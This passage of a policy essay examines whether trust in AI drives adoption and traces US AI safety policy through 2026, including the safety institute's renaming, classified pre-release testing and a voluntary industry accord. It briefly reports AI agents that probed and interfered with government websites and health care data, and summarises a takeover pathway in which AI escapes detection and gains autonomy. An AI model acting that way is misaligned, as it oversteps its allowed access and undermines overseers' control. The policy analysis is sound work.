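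The global survey is stronger evidence against Locascio's claim that people won't use a technology they don't trust. It found that 66 percent of respondents used AI regularly but only 46 percent were willing to trust it, so at least a fifth used it regularly without being willing to trust it. In Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, the same researchers report that people in emerging economies trust AI more and use it more, as the three-step argument would predict. But people in those economies also report greater benefits from AI, which could explain both the trust and the use.

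The weaker claim, that trust speeds adoption, has more support. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) found in a survey that people who trusted chatbots more used them more for emotional support. In its statistical model, a one-standard-deviation difference in trust was associated with a difference of 0.35 in use, compared with 0.48 for perceived benefits. Confidence in privacy was the strongest predictor of trust. The study can't establish whether trust came before use, and people may come to trust a chatbot because they use it.

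People who don't use chatbots also give reasons that involve trust. Pew asked them about five possible reasons, and they could name more than one. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Why don’t people use chatbots?* that 54 percent of non-users named concern about their personal information as a major reason and 45 percent named distrust of the chatbots' accuracy. These groups make up about 28 and 23 percent of all adults, so better privacy and accuracy could in principle win over many people. But 60 percent of non-users named lack of interest as a major reason, and 67 percent said they were unlikely to start within a year.

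A survey of more than 2,300 Australians, reported by CFOtech Australia, is more favourable to the argument. Nearly half said they were open to using AI but were waiting for safeguards. However, they were only stating an intention, and some may have found it easier to tell a pollster they were waiting for safeguards than to say they weren't interested.

The institutes' joint test covered biology, cybersecurity, software development and safeguards against misuse, but not privacy or everyday accuracy, so even a perfect result would have done little to reassure these non-users. Pew did not offer misuse by other people as a reason for avoiding chatbots, so its survey could not have detected that concern.

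### Confidence in companies and government

Americans' trust in AI companies did not rise as their use of chatbots grew. In both 2024 and 2026, 59 percent told Pew that they had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62 to 67 percent.

The overall change was modest, but the shifts within each party were large. After Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden, the share lacking confidence in government regulation fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans and rose by 20 points, to 74 percent, among Democrats. Yet in February 2026 Republicans and Democrats used chatbots at almost the same rate, 49 and 50 percent. If confidence in regulators strongly affected adoption, the rates might differ more, although Democrats could have used chatbots more than Republicans earlier and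 since lost that lead.

Trust in federal information has shifted in the same way. AP-NORC found that the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26 to 49 percent between 2024 and 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72 to 41 percent. Views abroad also seem to follow politics. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 57 percent of Turks with a favourable opinion of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 percent of those with an unfavourable one. A government test result, however good the test, would probably reassure mainly people who already trust that government.

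Building trust in AI could also weaken support for safety rules. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that Americans who trusted the government were more likely to support AI regulation, but high trust in AI may reduce that support. This is another reason to doubt that the three steps form a virtuous cycle.

### Business buyers

Large organisations have the staff to ask for assurance, and they probably have stronger reasons than individual users to want it. They answer to regulators and clients for what their software does, and they may run it on thousands of cases that nobody checks individually.

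The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* (2026) gives some evidence of this demand. Its writer, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, describes meetings at which leaders from Wall Street, technology and government wanted assurance that AI was reliable, secure, confidential and safe. They thought this would remove barriers to deployment and give American AI a competitive advantage. The paper is probably the closest match to what the institute had in mind, but it reports what people said at the council's own events and gives no figures on purchases. Nguyen also notes that organisations continue to explore mostly Chinese models, which anyone can download, for high-stakes decisions, so some buyers are evidently willing to go ahead before they have the assurance they want.

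Campaigners for stricter safety make the same economic argument. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the main barrier to adoption is that "people simply don't trust" AI systems, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He called for an independent authority to test systems before they go on sale, and predicted a large economic boost from reliable tools built for specific purposes. That boost would come partly from a different kind of product, so not all of it depends on testing.

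The best experiment on managers is evidence against Raimondo's argument. In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned more than a thousand American managers to see different proposed AI regulations. Larsen's summary, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, reports that this made managers regard safety, privacy and transparency as more important but reduced their intention to adopt AI. The experiment predates ChatGPT and concerned rules that the managers' own companies might have to follow. A certificate that a supplier had already obtained might have had the opposite effect, since it would save the buyer work.

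*AI Laws and AI Adoption* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, argues that regulation does not discourage the public from using AI, because interest in ChatGPT is no lower in American states with more AI laws. But the paper measures interest by internet searches, which are a poor substitute for data on use, and states with more AI laws may differ from the others in many other ways.

### From use to new products

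Wider use does not always bring in money for developing new products. Pew counted users rather than paying customers, and free users cost a chatbot's maker money. Investors may still fund development because they expect those users to pay eventually. A few large business contracts could do more to fund development than millions of casual users.

Developers can use usage data to find where a model fails and which answers people prefer. But collecting it may reduce trust and adoption, the earlier steps of the argument, because concern about personal information is one of the main reasons people give for avoiding chatbots. User satisfaction can also mislead developers. In the experiment with warning labels, people warned that the system was flattering them felt just as understood and cared for as people who were not. A company that trained its models to maximise these feelings might produce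 more flattery rather than better answers.

The evidence is strongest for new applications. Pew found that 24 percent of American adults used chatbots to create or edit images or videos, 20 percent for medical advice, 20 percent for diet and fitness information, and 10 percent for emotional support. Each of these uses of a general-purpose product could lead to a more specialised one, though the survey did not measure how often companies have built them. In medicine, Bracic and colleagues note that the FDA has authorised more than 1,000 AI devices. Innovation in medical applications has therefore continued under mandatory review, but there is no comparison to show whether the review helped.

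Wide use can also entrench existing products, because a better newcomer may struggle if people stay with what they know. In Pew's survey, 44 percent of adults, or about nine in ten chatbot users, used ChatGPT, while 24 percent of adults used Google's Gemini and 6 percent used Anthropic's Claude. So far people do not seem very attached to a single chatbot, since the shares for the seven chatbots in the survey add up to an average of more than two per user. Some of that overlap may come from companies building chatbots into products that people already had.

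Certification could make entrenchment worse. In the British experiment, the uncertified system became less appealing to participants even though they had no evidence that anything was wrong with it. If getting certified were slow or expensive, a small developer with a safe product could lose customers to a larger company that had been certified first.

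## US policy on AI safety since 2025

Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul meetings, that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Vance argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and that large companies might be asking for safety rules to protect themselves from smaller rivals. He did not dismiss every concern about safety, but he treated it as competing with progress for attention, whereas Raimondo had treated safety as a cause of progress.

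Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, announced on 3 June 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation (US Department of Commerce, 2025). He promised that standards would no longer limit innovators, but also that the centre would keep AI systems secure by national security standards. Carvao (2025) called this language "somewhat contradictory" and thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation. Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group ARI welcomed the change in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saying the institute's core mission would continue under a new name. MacKenzie was largely right about the work, since the centre stayed within NIST and continued to test models by agreement with their makers.

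### Trust in the AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy, summarises measures to remove regulations and to consider a state's AI climate when awarding federal funds. The plan also supports evaluations, biosecurity and interpretability, which is research into how models work internally.

The Trump administration's plan kept the link between trust and adoption. It describes slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, as a bigger constraint than any shortage of AI tools. It attributes the slow pace in sectors such as health care partly to "distrust or lack of understanding of the technology", along with complex regulation and a lack of clear standards for managing risk.

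The plan differs from Raimondo's argument on where trust comes from. Its main remedy is a "try-first" culture, in which organisations experiment with AI under relaxed rules while NIST helps to develop standards for each sector. If people learn to trust AI by using it, adoption comes before trust, the reverse of the order in Raimondo's argument. The chatbot surveys are compatible with either order.

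The institute still uses part of the old argument. A March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026) lists the spread of AI through the American economy first among the institute's focus areas. NIST also describes a standards initiative for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, as a way to ensure that the next generation of AI is "widely adopted with confidence". This wording is very close to the 2024 strategy's "trust provides confidence in adoption", but it omits the strategy's opening words about safety.

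### The institute and the network in 2026

The institute changed its name again in 2026 to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump had told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The international network also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. It still publishes shared advice on testing, and the American and British institutes still work together.

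By some measures the institute does more than it did under Raimondo. She named two testing partners, and in May 2026 the institute added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It has also assessed several Chinese models, agreed to help evaluate AI that federal agencies buy, and drafted guidance on measuring how much a model helps people do things they could not otherwise do. According to its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute limits its risk evaluations to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which are close to the dangers that Raimondo and Kelly put first. But it is now also charged with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

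The most important testing may be moving away from NIST. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to design a voluntary testing framework. Officials develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability, and the NSA's director then decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. NIST's director is only one of the officials the agencies must consult. The order also rules out using the framework as a basis for mandatory licensing.

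Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, noted that the framework might build on the institute's existing evaluations, which began under Biden. But the White House has become more involved in the institute. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported in October that three senior CAISI officials were to move to the White House. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited two White House officials to help manage the institute.

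The public has seen little of the new process. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that only a select group of companies would know the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished more than a month later. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. Secret tests can still make models safer, but they can't do much to build trust, the first step in Raimondo's argument. A hospital or bank could learn more from the guidance that Kelly's staff published in 2024.

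On 29 September 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The accord's status is uncertain, as the headline of CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) shows. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Independent audits could build trust if the auditors publish what they find and customers believe them. If the auditors report only to the companies, the accord has the same weakness as the secret framework.

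### The case for speed

People who want faster development object that safety institutions invite regulation. A government office that tests models produces methods, experts and evidence of danger, all of which a later Congress could use to write binding rules. The White House has been wary of even appearing to oversee models. In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, it denied overseeing them, saying such oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

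Yet the Trump administration, which is hostile to regulation, kept the institute and expanded its testing. It would have had strong reason to close the institute if it thought the work led inevitably to regulation. The objection still has some force in the longer term, because a future government could attach penalties to tests that are now voluntary. But that concerns what others might do with the institute's work, and the tests may be worth having anyway.

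The other objection is that delay helps China. In September 2026, Trump was asked whether the industry should slow down or face tighter regulation. He replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times. Some supporters of regulation share the concern. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden's White House on AI, argues in GZERO Media's *Why Washington can't slow down AI* (2026) that stronger regulation is urgently needed, but accepts that the race with China makes it harder to slow down.

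How much a check matters depends on how long it takes compared with the American lead and the commercial life of a model. If the 30-day testing period delays a release by a full month, adoption would have to be about 4 percent faster to make up for it over two years, by the break-even formula used above for older technologies. It would have to be 20 percent faster if the developer replaces the model after six months. The delay could be shorter than a month, because government testers can work while the company prepares the release, or longer, because trusted partners get the model after the government and before the public.

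Testing can also protect the American lead in AI. A country gains less from building a model first if foreign spies steal it or hackers use it against the country's own companies. The institute also checks Chinese models for backdoors and other security flaws, and credible findings could lead foreign buyers to choose American products. That would extend Raimondo's three-step argument to trade policy. But foreign buyers may discount the findings because they know the American government has an interest in the result.

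Daniel Castro accepts much of the case for speed but wants more safety work. In the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, published in September 2026, he responds to warnings from Anthropic employees, one of whom put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Castro argues that this number has no empirical basis and that extinction would require an AI to become far more capable, acquire goals that conflict with human interests, gain autonomy and resources, escape detection and overcome every remaining barrier. Researchers have shown some of these steps in controlled settings, but he sees little evidence that all of them will happen.

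Castro therefore favours testing models for dangerous capabilities, containing them better, strengthening cybersecurity and studying alignment, without holding back development. He adds that more capable AI could help with this research, for example by finding software vulnerabilities or testing safeguards, so a slowdown would also deprive researchers of useful tools.

This is a plausible defence of safety research that runs alongside development. It is weaker when a test finds a serious fault that will take two months to fix, because the company must then either wait or release the model with the fault. Castro's point that nobody has the data to support an estimate of 10 percent also applies to very low estimates.

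### Harm that customers do not pay for

People who want stricter safety object that customers' trust gives companies too little reason to protect anyone else. Suppose a precaution costs a company *c*, earns it *b* in extra profit because customers trust the product more, and prevents expected damage of *h* to other people. The company gains by taking the precaution only if *b* is greater than *c*. Society as a whole gains if *b* + *h* is greater than *c*. So the company will skip a worthwhile precaution whenever

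*b* < *c* < *b* + *h*.

In an invented example, a safeguard might cost $50 million, bring in $20 million (*b*) and prevent $200 million of expected damage to strangers (*h*). The company would lose $30 million by adopting it, although society would be $170 million better off. The three-step argument covers only *b*. Even if it is right that safety increases sales, companies would still do too little about third-party harm. The gap between the company's interest and society's is likely to be widest for dangers such as biological weapons, where *h* is enormous and *b* is probably close to zero.

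Courts could narrow the gap by making companies pay for the damage. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, and victims may struggle to prove that a particular model helped an attacker.

Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that stops to fix a fault can lose customers to one that doesn't. The Next Web criticized the June order on these grounds, pointing out that companies racing to release products could opt out of testing. A rule that binds every company removes this disadvantage, which is why airlines wanted one in the 1920s. But an American rule would not bind Chinese developers, so advocates of speed have a reasonable objection unless other countries adopt similar rules.

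Raimondo's claim can still be a reason to do some safety work, but it doesn't establish how much is enough. The case for a public institute therefore has to depend more on Kelly's separate reasons, such as the government's knowledge of weapons.

### When safety means delay

In her November 2024 speech in San Francisco, Raimondo denied that the institute's job was to stifle innovation. But she also said that developers should not release systems that nobody can certify as safe, and she asked for AI to advance at a manageable pace. These positions are in tension, because keeping a finished system off the market slows innovation, at least for a time. If nobody knows how to certify the most capable models, the delay could be long.

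Raimondo could have reconciled these statements by saying that a delay now would lead to more innovation later. That position is defensible, but it depends on how long the delay lasts and how much trust it builds, and she estimated neither. She could also have meant that safety work helps new applications while sometimes holding back new models. Her concern about pace seems to have been partly about jobs. She began the prepared text by recalling that earlier technologies had disrupted the job market and that workers had found new jobs "over time".

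In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for companies to "pace the frontier". Castro's article for the Center for Data Innovation lists OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk among those who expressed support for slowing down. If caution won companies enough business from customers who trusted them, Amodei would have had less need to appeal to other companies.

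A company that slowed down alone would take a commercial risk. If it released a model six weeks late, the model would need to gain users about 13 percent faster to catch up within a year of the original release date. The company might make up the difference with business customers who value caution, but it can't make them wait, and some might go to its rivals.

Carelessness can also delay AI development. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) describes months of debate over AI agents that had interfered with government websites and health care data. It links to a report that OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government sites. This fits Kelly's argument that accidents hold innovation back.

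### Whether voluntary work heads off regulation

Raimondo also argued in 2024 that safety work would help the industry avoid "overly burdensome regulation". Trump used the same phrase in the June 2026 order, saying his administration refused to impose such regulation.

At the federal level, events are consistent with her prediction. Companies cooperated with voluntary testing, and the September accord left them to police themselves. According to an Associated Press article published by KQED, the country was further from governing AI than it had been a few years earlier. But the administration opposed regulation from the start, so the companies' cooperation may have made no difference.

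The states provide a better test, because many of their legislators did not share the administration's view. California and New York went ahead with laws on the most advanced models, as the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes, even though the leading companies were already working with the institute. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the US House published a draft bill of more than 250 pages. According to the consultancy EY (2026), it would require outside audits, transparency reports, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. It would also temporarily suspend some state AI laws, which may appeal to companies that would rather follow one set of rules than several.

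Voluntary safety work may influence the content of rules more than it prevents them. Legislators can more easily require an audit once auditors and companies have worked out how to do one, and their rule is probably cheaper to follow than one drafted without that experience. If so, Raimondo was right that cooperation could spare the industry *burdensome* rules, but the advocates of speed were also right that cooperation could make rules more likely.

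### Raimondo's position in 2026

Raimondo does not support slowing AI down. In June 2026 she and Eric Holcomb, a Republican former governor of Indiana, founded RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers whose jobs AI may change or eliminate. In Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI* (2026), an interview on the day of the launch, she said of slowing AI, "I don't even know what that means, truthfully", and asked how anyone could do it globally. She also called for some regulation, especially on safety, and said the government needed to test models before release. "I did this when I was secretary," she added, although the testing in her time was voluntary.

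Raimondo made a similar argument in the autumn. The standfirst of her *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI* (2026) calls for outcompeting China on AI while working with it on the risks. On 13 October she told a conference in New Delhi that she was not asking for AI to slow down, but that countries needed common standards because none could manage the technology alone, according to 凤凰网's *曾主掌对华芯片管制的美前商务部长，喊话AI全球合作* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage.

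Her main argument is now about jobs. She told Masters of Scale that if AI made a few people immensely rich while unemployment soared, the result would be riots, regulation that stops AI and a Chinese victory. This resembles her 2024 argument that protecting people keeps the technology moving, but she now focuses on lost work rather than unsafe models, and on voters' tolerance rather than customers' trust. She also acknowledged a "collective action problem": all companies would benefit from a stable economy, but each has reason to leave the cost of retraining to others. The same reasoning applies to costly safety precautions. Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI help fund her organisation, so she has some interest in asking companies to contribute without asking them to slow down.

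The Harvard Crimson's *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026) reports that Raimondo said at Harvard in November that she had "almost no confidence" that the federal government would act on job losses before a massive crisis. RAISE US can work around federal inaction by going to state governors. The pre-deployment testing she wants is harder to arrange through governors, because she assigns it to the federal government.
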